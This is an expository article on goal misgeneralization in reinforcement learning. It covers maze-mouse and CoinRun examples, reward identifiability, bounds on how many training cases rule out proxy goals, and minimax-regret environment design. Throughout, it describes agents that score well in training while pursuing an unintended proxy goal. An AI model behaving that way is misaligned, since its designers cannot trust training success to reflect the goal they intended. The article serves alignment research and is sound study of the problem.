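# Environment diversity and randomization as provable remedies for goal ambiguity

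## What makes a trained goal ambiguous?

In machine learning, a trained goal is ambiguous when more than one goal fits everything that happened in training. Success in training then doesn't show which of those goals the system's behaviour will serve elsewhere. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a program can collect full reward throughout training, then act competently in a new situation towards a goal its designers never chose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on this failure, which is called goal misgeneralization. One remedy is to train in environments so varied, or with features so thoroughly randomized, that only the intended goal still fits. Under some assumptions, theorists can prove that this remedy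 works and calculate how many environments it needs, though they can also prove that it fails for some ambiguities.

Suppose a program is trained to steer a simulated mouse through mazes. The walls differ from maze to maze, but the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and the program receives a reward when the mouse reaches it. The designer wants the mouse to find cheese, but a mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese gets the same reward. Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment with the cheese in the upper-right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, their network still steered the mouse to the corner. Similarly, their agents in the video game CoinRun, trained with a coin always at the end of the level, ran past the coin when it was elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025)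 uses the top-left corner instead, as do the examples below.

### States, rewards and policies

The usual model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines in the standard way. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the mouse's position in a maze with given walls and cheese. An action is a step in one of four directions. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Walls are part of the dynamics because a step into one leaves the mouse where it was. A reward function assigns a number to every transition. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards over a whole run. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of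 delay, so later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

An environment is all of this without the reward, and a level is one specific configuration of it, such as a particular arrangement of walls and location of the cheese. The reward function represents the goal. "Reach the cheese" is the intended goal, and "reach the corner" is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour in training but not in every situation. Saying that a policy pursues a goal means only that its behaviour scores well on that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) does not require the policy to represent the goal internally or to desire it.

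### How moving the cheese narrows the candidates

The consistent set contains every goal that fits everything seen in training. A small family of goals can illustrate how this set shrinks. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of *a* for entering the cheese's cell and *b* for entering the top-left corner, and the run ends when it enters either cell. Neither number is negative, and at least one is positive. The intended goal has *b* = 0, the pure corner goal has *a* = 0, and the family also includes every mixture of the two. While the cheese is in the corner, entering that cell gives a reward of *a* + *b*, so the shortest path to the corner is best under all these goals, and they all belong to the consistent set.

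If the cheese is moved to the bottom-right cell of an open 11-by-11 grid and γ is 0.9, a mouse that starts beside the top-left corner is one step from the corner and 19 steps from the cheese. The corner is then worth *b*, and the cheese is worth 0.9¹⁸ × *a*, or about 0.15*a*. If the correct behaviour from that square is to walk to the cheese, *b* can be at most about 15 percent of *a*. This level rules out the pure corner goal and most of the mixtures. The mixtures that put the least weight on the corner survive, and no other starting square or cheese position in this open grid would exclude them, because none makes the cheese farther away relative to the corner. Walls that lengthened the route to the cheese to 31 steps would lower the bound to about 4 percent.

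A level like this is a distinguishing case, meaning that the best behaviour for the proxy goal is suboptimal for the intended goal. Moving the cheese does not always produce one. If the cheese lies in the only corridor that leads to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner eats it on the way, so the level rules out neither goal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the consistent set an exact form for rewards that depend only on the state. Write *R* for the list of rewards, P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action *a*, and P_π for the same table under the policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

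(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected discounted reward from each state if the agent follows π. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares the expected value of the next state under π with that under action *a*. The inequality therefore holds when no single deviation from π increases the expected discounted reward. Every such condition is linear in *R*, so the rewards that fit one observed policy form a region with flat sides, and the rewards that fit several environments form the overlap of their regions. Adding an environment can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it.

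### Differences that no environment exposes

Some rewards in the consistent set differ numerically but lead to the same decisions. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does adding the same constant *c* to the reward of every state, since that raises the return of every policy by the same amount, *c*/(1 − γ). Amin and Singh compare this to a choice of units. Four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an agent the same incentives as four states with rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They prove that two non-constant rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment only if they are identical after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

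Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only because the process in their model never ends. If the episode ends when the mouse eats the cheese, a bonus for every step gives the mouse a reason not to eat. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and cheese worth 1, a mouse next to the cheese earns more by never eating it once the bonus exceeds 1/9.

Constant rewards also belong to the set, because if every state gives the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Zero reward satisfies the inequality above for any policy in any environment, so no series of experiments can exclude it. No method could reliably recognise a constant reward either, because an agent with nothing to gain may, by chance, behave exactly like an agent that wants cheese. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to recover the reward only up to scale and shift, and only when the true reward is not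 constant.

They call the ambiguity from scaling, shifting and constant rewards representational unidentifiability, and hold that it is unavoidable and mostly superficial. They call ambiguity experimental unidentifiability when the environments tried so far do not distinguish two rewards that some other environment would. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, so the reward could be only at *x*, or there could also be a small reward at a square *y* on the way. Rearranging the walls reveals that *y* is rewarded, and a further arrangement shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. The ambiguity between the cheese and the corner is experimental, which is the only kind that more environments can help resolve.

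How much leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues treat the data as a function *f* of the reward and the intended use as another function *g*. The ambiguity is harmless when any two rewards with the same *f* also have the same *g*. For example, any reward consistent with an expert's full optimal behaviour in one maze can be used to compute an optimal policy for that maze. This guarantee does not carry over to a maze with different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues let a reward depend on the state in which an action ends, so behaviour in one maze does not determine the reward for stepping through a wall, which matters if the wall is removed. They prove that a reward function that fits the first maze can give an action any expected reward in the new maze wherever the dynamics differ.

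Researchers also differ on when two goals count as agreeing in training. Amin and Singh say a goal fits if the observed policy is optimal for it, so a constant reward always fits. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, require both goals to have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say a level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one; the reverse need not hold. A constant reward fails both of these stricter tests whenever some behaviour is suboptimal for the intended goal.

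### Three meanings of "several environments"

The phrase has a formal meaning in three settings, with different things known and different things sought.

A reinforcement learner trains on many levels. The designer knows the reward function, can compute the reward in every training level, and often controls which levels a simulator produces. The designer wants a policy that also performs well on the intended goal in levels outside training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the difficulty as a change in proportions, where levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals are rare in training and common afterward. They assume that the reward signal stays reliable in those rare levels and that the designer can train on them once they are found.

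Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse task of inferring a reward from behaviour. An observer knows the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor of each environment and watches an expert, whom the observer assumes to act optimally or nearly so. The observer tries to recover the expert's reward, which is unknown but the same in every environment. In Amin and Singh's version, the observer may also choose the environments, as a psychologist might rebuild a maze to learn what a mouse is after. They treat separately the case in which the observer sees the expert's whole policy and the case in which the observer sees only the expert's paths, which don't show what the expert would do in unvisited states.

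For a classifier, an environment is a data distribution. The learner gets labelled examples from several distributions, usually marked by source, and looks for a labelling rule that stays accurate on a new one. Suppose it must classify photographs of mazes by whether they contain cheese. A lamp is lit in nearly all the photographs with cheese in one collection, but in barely half of those in another. The lamp is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between collections, while the look of the cheese is an invariant feature. In Shah and colleagues' scheme, classifiers and reinforcement learners both select a function from inputs to outputs, with labels as the outputs for classifiers and actions for reinforcement learners, and problems can arise when two functions both do well on the training data but differ on the test data.

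Results about observers bear on training too. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment, an observer who watches an optimal policy there cannot tell which goal it follows. A trainer who scores policies there cannot tell either, because a policy that gets the top score for one goal also gets it for the other. Langosco and colleagues draw this parallel, but it is weaker in the other direction. If a set of environments identifies the reward for an observer, a policy that matches the expert in all of them cannot be optimal for a materially different reward, except a constant one. But this assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, which finite training seldom achieves, and that it follows some reward function.

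### What the data permit and what a network adopts

The consistent set contains the goals that the training data permit, but the theorems mostly don't address which of them a network will learn. For instance, Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals that diverge badly elsewhere, a procedure that may output any agent capable in training may output one that pursues the wrong goal. This assumes that the procedure is indifferent between all such agents, which real training probably never is. Langosco and colleagues call the existence of a proxy necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. Misgeneralization also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others. They expect this bias to favour proxies that use simpler features or give reward more often.

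*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 region of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network goes to the top-right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. This behaviour looks more like one of the mixed goals above than like either pure goal.

Inductive bias also doesn't follow an obvious rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents tend to favour shape over colour. They trained 108 agents in mazes that held a single coloured shape, some on one goal and some on two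 in succession, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Although training had not determined how the agents should choose between two objects, their choices were orderly. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90 percent of the time. Features of the first goal also still had some influence after a second stage of training that no longer rewarded them. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same task, with the same goals consistent with that task, and still choose differently because of their earlier training.

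A network can pursue a goal for part of its training even when the data rule that goal out. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) placed the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at random in the rest. Their mouse at first moved up or left with equal probability. Later it went straight to the top-left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in the last phase. They explain the sequence as a trade-off between regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, and the complexity of the policy. In their idealised Bayesian model, a simple policy whose regret is higher by δG and whose complexity is lower by δλ is favoured until the number of episodes *n* satisfies *n*/log *n* = δλ/δG. The smaller the loss in return from ignoring the cheese,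 the longer the corner policy lasts. The experiments confirm only the qualitative pattern, in which regret drops abruptly as complexity rises, and it is an open problem how closely ordinary gradient training follows the formula.

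## How many cases does it take to rule out wrong goals?

Under stated assumptions, we can use counting and probability to work out how many cases the data need to exclude a proxy goal. This is a simpler question than how soon a network drops the excluded goal, which depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the designer can list *N* candidate goals, including the intended one, and each candidate calls for exactly one answer in every case. A case is a level, a query or an example, and its answer might be the mouse's next step or a yes or no. A case excludes a candidate if the correct answer differs from the candidate's.

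### Cases drawn at random

Assume that training draws cases independently from a fixed distribution, and that a random case excludes any given wrong goal with probability at least *p*. A particular wrong goal then survives *n* cases with probability at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−*pn*). There are fewer than *N* wrong goals, so the probability that any of them survives is less than *N* times this number. It is below *d* once

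*n* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/*d*)) / *p*.

For a million candidates and a failure probability *d* of 0.01, the numerator is about 18.4, so training needs 922 cases if *p* is 0.02 and about 184,000 if *p* is 0.0001. The number of candidates matters little because the number of cases grows only with its logarithm. A trillion candidates would raise 922 only to 1,612. Halving *p*, however, doubles the number of cases. A better analysis could not remove this dependence on *p*, since even a single wrong goal with a *p* of 0.02 has more than a 1 percent chance of surviving 227 cases.

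A designer rarely knows *p*, but can fix the number of cases and solve the bound for it. With probability 0.99, every candidate goal that still fits after 922 cases disagrees with the intended goal on less than 2 percent of cases from the same distribution. The bound doesn't limit how much harm the disagreement does or how often such cases arise after training, which is why rare distinguishing levels are a problem in reinforcement learning.

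If *p* is zero, no number of random cases is enough. Suppose a simulator draws the distance to the cheese from a continuous range, and a wrong goal differs from the intended one only at exactly three metres. That distance is possible but has probability zero, so random training will almost surely never include it. A designer can rule out the wrong goal with one case by deliberately setting the distance to three metres, but cannot rule out a wrong goal that matches the intended one on every case the designer can produce.

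Many families of goals are infinite, such as all the ways of weighting cheese against the corner. For yes-or-no answers, ln *N* is then replaced by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, gives the usual rough figure that a family with VC dimension *v* needs about *v*/ε random cases to bring the disagreement below ε. On *m* cases, the goals in such a family produce at most about *m*ᵛ different patterns of answers, so even an infinite family is effectively finite once the cases are fixed.

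### Cases chosen one at a time

A questioner who chooses each case after seeing the previous answers can often manage with far fewer cases. But *k* yes-or-no answers form only 2ᵏ patterns, and two goals with the same pattern cannot be told apart, so identifying one of *N* goals takes at least log₂ *N* cases in the worst case. For a million goals, the minimum is 20, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If each answer is one of the mouse's four possible steps, the minimum drops to 10.

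To reach the minimum number of cases, each query must split the remaining candidates evenly. Suppose the mouse should fetch cheese up to some distance *t* and ignore it beyond that, where *t* is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Asking about distance 512 leaves 512 candidates whatever the answer, and ten such halvings identify *t*. Random distances take about 1,500 draws on average, because only a case at distance *t* rules out *t* − 1 and only a case at *t* + 1 rules out *t* + 1. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) makes the same comparison in terms of error. For a threshold rule, the error after *n* cases falls roughly as 1/*n* if the cases are random and as 1/2ⁿ if they are chosen.

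Generalized binary search always asks the query that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, proves that it needs only a constant times log *N* queries for *N* candidates if two conditions hold. First, for some random mix of queries, every candidate must give each answer a fair share of the time. Second, it must be possible to move from any query to any other in small steps, with only a few candidates changing their answer at each step. If most of the remaining candidates answer yes at one end of such a path and no at the other, some query in between must split them nearly evenly, unless only a few candidates are left. Linear rules, which answer yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other, meet both conditions when any point in space can be a query. Each query then removes at least a third of the remaining candidates,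 so 35 queries are enough for a million.

In some classes, no query splits the candidates evenly. Suppose the intended goal is to fetch the cheese in every maze, and there are 999,999 wrong goals, each differing from it in just one maze, with a different maze for each. A query whose correct answer is to fetch the cheese then rules out only one wrong goal, so confirming the intended goal takes *N* − 1 queries, or 999,999. Choosing cases at random is even less efficient, because *p* is about one in a million and the bound becomes 18.4 million.

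Nowak has a similar example and points out that the number of questions would be logarithmic again if the questioner could ask whether the exception lies anywhere in a given half of the mazes. Twenty answers would then be enough, but someone who can only watch the mouse in one maze at a time cannot ask that question.

Dasgupta shows that restricting the available cases can have the same effect on linear rules. Suppose the correct rule answers no at all *m* points on a circle. For each point, another linear rule answers yes there and no at all the others, so the questioner has to ask about all *m* points to rule these out. Nowak's questioner avoids this by asking about points far outside the circle, where about half of those rules answer yes. A designer who must choose from a fixed set of recorded cases is in Dasgupta's situation, while having a flexible simulator is closer to Nowak's.

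Typical goals can be easier than the worst one. If the correct rule is equally likely to be any linear labelling of the points on the circle, the expected number of queries grows only as log *m*. But Dasgupta constructs classes in which even the average is at least *m*/8. In general, when all candidates are equally likely, splitting them as evenly as possible needs at most 4 ln *N* times as many queries on average as the best possible strategy. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 55 for a million candidates.

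The same counts apply to learning what people prefer. Ranking 20 items by comparing two at a time involves 190 possible pairs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts random comparisons until every pair has appeared, which takes about 1,107 on average for 20 items. A ranking needs fewer, about 674 on average, because the whole order is known once the 19 pairs of neighbours have appeared. A standard sorting procedure that chooses its comparisons needs at most 69. The paper notes that such a procedure needs each answer before it can choose the next comparison, and that sorting relies on preferences being reliable and transitive.

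Measured gains can be smaller. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which a reward model needed 958 random queries to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10 percent. Two methods of choosing the queries reduced this number to 563 and 413. Many of these queries were needed to predict preferences between options with nearly equal reward. On a test set without such pairs, the better method needed about 50.

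### When the designer already knows the goal

A designer who knows the intended goal only has to find cases that rule out every other candidate. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call a set of labelled cases a teaching sequence for a goal if that goal is the only candidate that fits all of them. The teaching dimension of a class of goals is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the goal that needs the most cases. For the mouse that fetches cheese up to distance *t*, two cases, yes at *t* and no at *t* + 1, are enough however many candidates there are.

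The teaching dimension can be far below or far above log₂ *N*. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which each goal has a case where it alone calls for yes, so one case is enough to teach any goal. Their example of the opposite extreme has the same structure as the class of single-maze exceptions, where teaching the goal without exceptions takes *N* − 1 cases even though the teacher knows the goal. If that goal were removed from the class, one case would be enough to teach any of the others. The cases a questioner uses to identify a goal would also teach it, so the worst-case number of queries cannot be smaller than the teaching dimension.

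Every class of *N* candidate goals contains at least one that can be taught with at most log₂ *N* cases. One can find such a goal by starting with all the candidates, picking a case on which they disagree, keeping the smaller group, and repeating until one goal is left. The cases used form a teaching sequence for that goal. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) shows that a simple greedy construction can do no better than this in the worst case. The log₂ *N* guarantee is of little use to a designer whose intended goal needs many more cases.

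Goldman and Kearns require the sequence to work for any learner whose final goal fits the cases, so they assume nothing about inductive bias. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) describes a less demanding model, preference-based teaching, in which the learner ranks the candidates and the cases need not exclude those ranked below the intended goal. The goal "fetch the cheese in every maze" needs no cases if the learner ranks it above all its exceptions, but still needs all 999,999 if the learner ranks the exceptions higher. A designer would have to know the ranking to rely on fewer cases, and the experiments on colour and shape suggest that a network's ranking is hard to predict.

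Finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to the set-cover problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item. Here, each case corresponds to the set of wrong goals it excludes. The problem is NP-hard, but repeatedly choosing the case that excludes the most remaining goals gives a sequence within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this approach to demonstrations. Each demonstrated action excludes rewards that would make another action better, and the algorithm adds demonstrations until they impose every constraint that the expert's whole policy would.

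*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several environments. The teacher is given the reward, picks environments that together allow every constraint, and then picks feedback within them. The paper tests this on small gridworlds and on grids with lava, comparing it with the same amount of feedback drawn uniformly. In the gridworlds, rewards learned from the chosen feedback led to no regret in held-out layouts, while rewards learned from uniform feedback led to some. With demonstrations, the chosen feedback came from 4.3 gridworlds on average and the uniform feedback from 5.2, so the advantage seems to come mostly from which environments and demonstrations the teacher used, and less from how many environments.

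They also found that the best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. With five items of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards. This is because one demonstration compares the expert's choice with many alternatives, while a comparison of two paths adds only one constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones.

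### Twenty random features

The number of cases needed to rule out wrong goals depends on the class of candidate goals. This is easiest to see when the cases stay the same and only the list of candidates changes. Suppose each case has 20 features that are on or off, such as a lit lamp or a red door, and a simulator sets each one by an independent fair coin toss. The correct answer is yes exactly when the first feature is on.

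If the only candidates are the 20 rules that follow a single feature, each of the 19 wrong ones gives the right answer half the time. The probability that any survives *n* random cases is at most 19/2ⁿ, which is below 0.01 for *n* = 11. (The general formula gives 16, because e^(−*pn*) is well above (1 − *p*)ⁿ when *p* is large.)

A parity rule outputs yes when an odd number of the features in some set are on. With 20 features, there are 2²⁰ such rules, and any two of them disagree on exactly half of all feature combinations. The probability that any wrong rule fits all n random cases is therefore below 2²⁰/2ⁿ, so 27 cases are enough to bring it under 1%.

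If any Boolean rule is allowed, then for each unseen combination there is a wrong rule that errs only on that combination. Ruling out every wrong rule therefore requires seeing all 1,048,576 combinations. It takes about 19.4 million random draws to see them all with probability 0.99.

The table also includes rules that output yes when every feature in some set is on. There are as many of these rules as there are parities. The last two columns give the worst-case number of queries needed by a questioner who doesn't know the goal, and the number of cases needed by a teacher who does.

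| Candidate rules | Number of candidates | Random cases | Chosen queries, goal unknown | Cases for a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature is on | 20 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Every feature in a set is on | 1,048,576 | 29 | 20 | 2 |
| An odd number in a set are on | 1,048,576 | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Any Boolean rule | 2^1,048,576 | about 19.4 million | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In the second row, the teacher uses two cases. One has only the first feature on, and its answer, yes, shows that the set contains no other feature. The other has every feature on except the first, and its answer, no, shows that the set contains the first. For parities, the teacher needs 20 cases. Goldman and Kearns prove that in any class closed under exclusive-or, as the parities are, each new informative case removes at least half of the remaining wrong rules, so 20 cases are enough. Nineteen are too few because they always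 leave at least two parities that fit the answers.

The number of cases needed therefore depends on the class of goals being considered. The 27 cases that exclude every wrong parity still leave at least 2^1,048,549 Boolean rules that fit. The class of rules that depend on three or fewer features lies between these extremes, with at most 291,840 members. Each wrong rule in this class differs from the intended rule on at least an eighth of the combinations of feature values, so 129 random cases are enough.

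The cases also can't show which class of rules the learner is choosing from. Goldman and Kearns give short teaching sequences for rules made of *k* alternative conditions, but these work only if the learner knows *k*. Otherwise, it can add another condition whatever examples it sees. A large network can represent far more than parities or three-feature rules, so any claim that a small number of cases is enough for it relies on an assumption about its inductive bias.

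### When some answers are wrong

All these counts assume correct answers. If a learner discards every candidate that conflicts with an answer, one wrong answer permanently eliminates the intended goal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* for a method that learns a reward from a person's choices between pairs of robot movements.

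With random cases, the learner can instead pick the candidate that fits the most answers. Suppose each yes-or-no answer is wrong independently with probability α. By a standard Chernoff bound, *p* in the formula becomes *p*(1 − 2√(α(1 − α))). If α is 10 percent, *p* becomes 0.4*p*, and the number of cases rises from 922 to about 2,300. As α approaches one half, the number grows without limit.

When the learner chooses its queries, the simplest remedy for wrong answers is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, Nowak's bound for this method requires 48 repetitions of each of the 20 queries that locate one of a million thresholds, or 960 answers in all, to keep the failure probability at 0.01. His better method keeps every candidate and gives each a weight. It asks the query on which the weighted candidates are most evenly divided, then raises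 the relative weights of those that match the answer. A slightly randomized version needs 175 answers for the same guarantee.

Both methods rely on independent errors. If a person misjudges the same pair of movements the same way each time, asking again won't correct the error. Xie and colleagues instead assume a limit on the number of false choices in each batch. If at most two choices in a batch of ten are false, they keep every reward that fits at least eight. This never rules out the true reward, but it also keeps more wrong ones. Their bound on the number of queries applies only when every choice is true.

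They tested the method on simulated robots, with a program that flipped a fixed share of the choices. On a walking task, a planner using the true reward scored 473. With no false choices, their method scored 459 and a baseline scored 444. With 30 percent of choices false, the scores were 417 and 277. They set the limit in these tests to the actual error rate, which a designer would not normally know. In a separate test on the same task with 20 percent of choices false, a limit of 30 percent did little harm, but a limit of zero reduced performance sharply.

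## What if the cases that separate two goals are rare in training?

Most of the counts so far assume that a learner discards a goal once a case contradicts it. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy to raise its average return over many levels, and a policy can have a high average while failing every level of a rare kind. A mouse that fails in one maze in a thousand still has a nearly perfect record, and drawing more mazes from the same distribution doesn't change that proportion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a corner-seeking mouse can count as well trained when the training objective is average return, but not when it is performance on the worst levels.

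### A shift in proportions

The model compares the intended goal with one proxy goal, level by level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Because one such policy is enough, a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the corner counts as distinguishing. Every policy in that maze is equally good for the corner goal, including one that avoids the cheese. If *C* is above zero, some levels fall into neither class, because a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall short on the intended goal, but never by more than *C*. The model leaves these levels out.

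A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a change in how common these levels are. A share α of the training levels is *C*-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the *C*-distinguishing share rises to β. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a high average is not enough

Finite training rarely finds the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that it finds an arbitrary policy whose average return is within ε of the best, where all returns lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem shows that if α is at most ε, at least one policy within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in every level and, after training, falls more than β*C* short of the best average return on the intended goal.

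The proof builds this policy level by level. In each *C*-distinguishing level, the policy follows a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal but loses more than *C*, which exists by definition. In every other level, it follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal, which by definition loses no return. One policy can combine all these behaviours because it observes the level it is in. During training, it loses return only in the share α of levels that are distinguishing, and at most 1 in each, so its average shortfall is at most α, which is within ε. After training, it loses more than *C* in a share β of levels, so its average shortfall is at least β*C*.

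Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.02. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is half the tolerance. If 90 percent of later levels are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average loss rises above 0.45.

Conversely, a policy that loses at least *C* in every distinguishing level has an average shortfall of at least α*C* in training, so it falls outside the tolerance once α exceeds ε/*C*. If ε is 0.02 and *C* is 0.5, this happens when more than 4 percent of the training levels are distinguishing. Between 2 and 4 percent, whether the policy falls outside the tolerance depends on how much more than 0.5 it loses in those levels. Even above 4 percent, a policy can pursue the proxy goal some of the time and stay within the tolerance. If a tenth of the training levels are distinguishing,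 a mouse can ignore the cheese in two fifths of them, losing 0.5 each time, and still be only 0.02 short of the best average.

A designer can respond by raising α or lowering ε. To raise α directly, the designer has to know which levels are distinguishing, which requires knowing the proxy goal in advance. Lowering ε far enough is hard when distinguishing levels are very rare. If one training level in 10,000 is distinguishing and *C* is 0.5, training has to come within 0.00005 of the best average to exclude the corner policy.

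### Training against the worst levels

The alternative is to choose training levels by the policy's regret, which is the gap between its return and the best return possible in a level. Under the objective that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call minimax expected regret, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the policy's expected regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary's best choice is a set of mazes with the cheese far from the corner, and the mouse trains on those until it fetches the cheese. The adversary doesn't need a description of the corner goal to find these mazes, because it only has to look for mazes in which the mouse does badly.

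Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best average return under every distribution of levels in the level space. Because the policy observes the level, a single policy can be optimal in every level and have no regret in any of them. The lowest possible maximum regret is then zero, so a policy within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε in each level. Its average regret is therefore also at most ε under any mixture of these levels after training.

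This argument does not depend on α, β, *C* or the proxy goal. If ε is 0.02 and the mouse loses 0.5 in even one possible maze, it fails the test, however improbable that maze was in training. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best average return under every distribution must be within ε of the best on minimax expected regret. A designer who wants protection against every shift therefore has to reach this objective by some method, though protection against one particular shift may require less.

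The proof is short because the objective already requires good behaviour in every level. The difficulty is therefore in search rather than generalization. The guarantee still assumes that the designer can train in the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. For example, if a simulator can only put cheese in the corner, a policy that always goes to the corner has no regret.

The guarantee also depends on the adversary finding the worst levels. If the adversary always gets within η of the highest expected regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. With ε at 0.02 and η at 0.3, the policy may lose 0.32 on average after training. If the adversary never finds a distinguishing level, η can be as large as the corner policy's whole loss, and the guarantee then no longer rules that policy out.

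### When the mouse cannot see the whole maze

The second theorem also requires the policy to observe the level. Suppose instead that the mouse sees only the neighbouring squares, and that two mazes look identical at a fork, with the cheese to the left in one and to the right in the other. If a wrong turn gives a regret of 0.6, then every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.3 in at least one of the mazes. A mouse that turns left or right with equal probability has exactly 0.3 in both, and no training can reduce the worst-case regret below that.

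Such irreducible regret weakens the guarantee in other mazes too. Since the maximum can't fall below 0.3, reducing regret in a maze where it is already lower than that doesn't improve the objective. A mouse could run to the corner wherever doing so gives a regret below 0.3 and still count as optimal. To account for this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term *g* to the bound, equal to the lowest achievable maximum regret minus the lowest regret achievable on the levels that follow training. If the mouse could do perfectly in all of those levels, *g* is 0.3 in this example, and with ε at 0.02 the policy's regret on them may be as high as 0.32.

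*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how this stalls training. Once the policy reaches the bound, the adversary supplies only levels whose regret cannot fall further, so learning stagnates even if the policy could still improve on other levels. The paper proposes a refinement of the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar refinement would address the gap by ranking policies first by their worst regret and then by their regret in the remaining levels.

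### Why worst-case return is no substitute

The adversary could instead minimize the policy's return, which doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but this fails if some levels can't be solved. If the level space contains one maze in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one that runs to the corner. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing that maze, because every policy has zero regret there.

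Levels that are merely hard cause a milder version of the same problem. If the best possible return in the hardest maze is 0.15, then a policy that earns 0.15 in every maze maximizes worst-case return, even though a better policy might earn nearly 1 in the easier mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general form of this result.

### Three grid worlds

Generating or selecting training levels in this way is called unsupervised environment design. *SPADE* (2026) traces this line of work to PAIRED (2020), in which an adversary generates levels that maximize the gap in return between two learners. The better learner stands in for the unknown best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods that instead keep a store of levels, and compared them with domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution.

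Prioritized level replay, or PLR, draws new levels from the training distribution and estimates the current policy's regret in them without training on them. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret in a store, and alternates between evaluating new levels and training the policy on stored ones. PLR can reuse only levels it has already drawn. The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just trained on and keeps the edited copies if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could move a wall or the mouse, for instance, but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels only from ones it already had.

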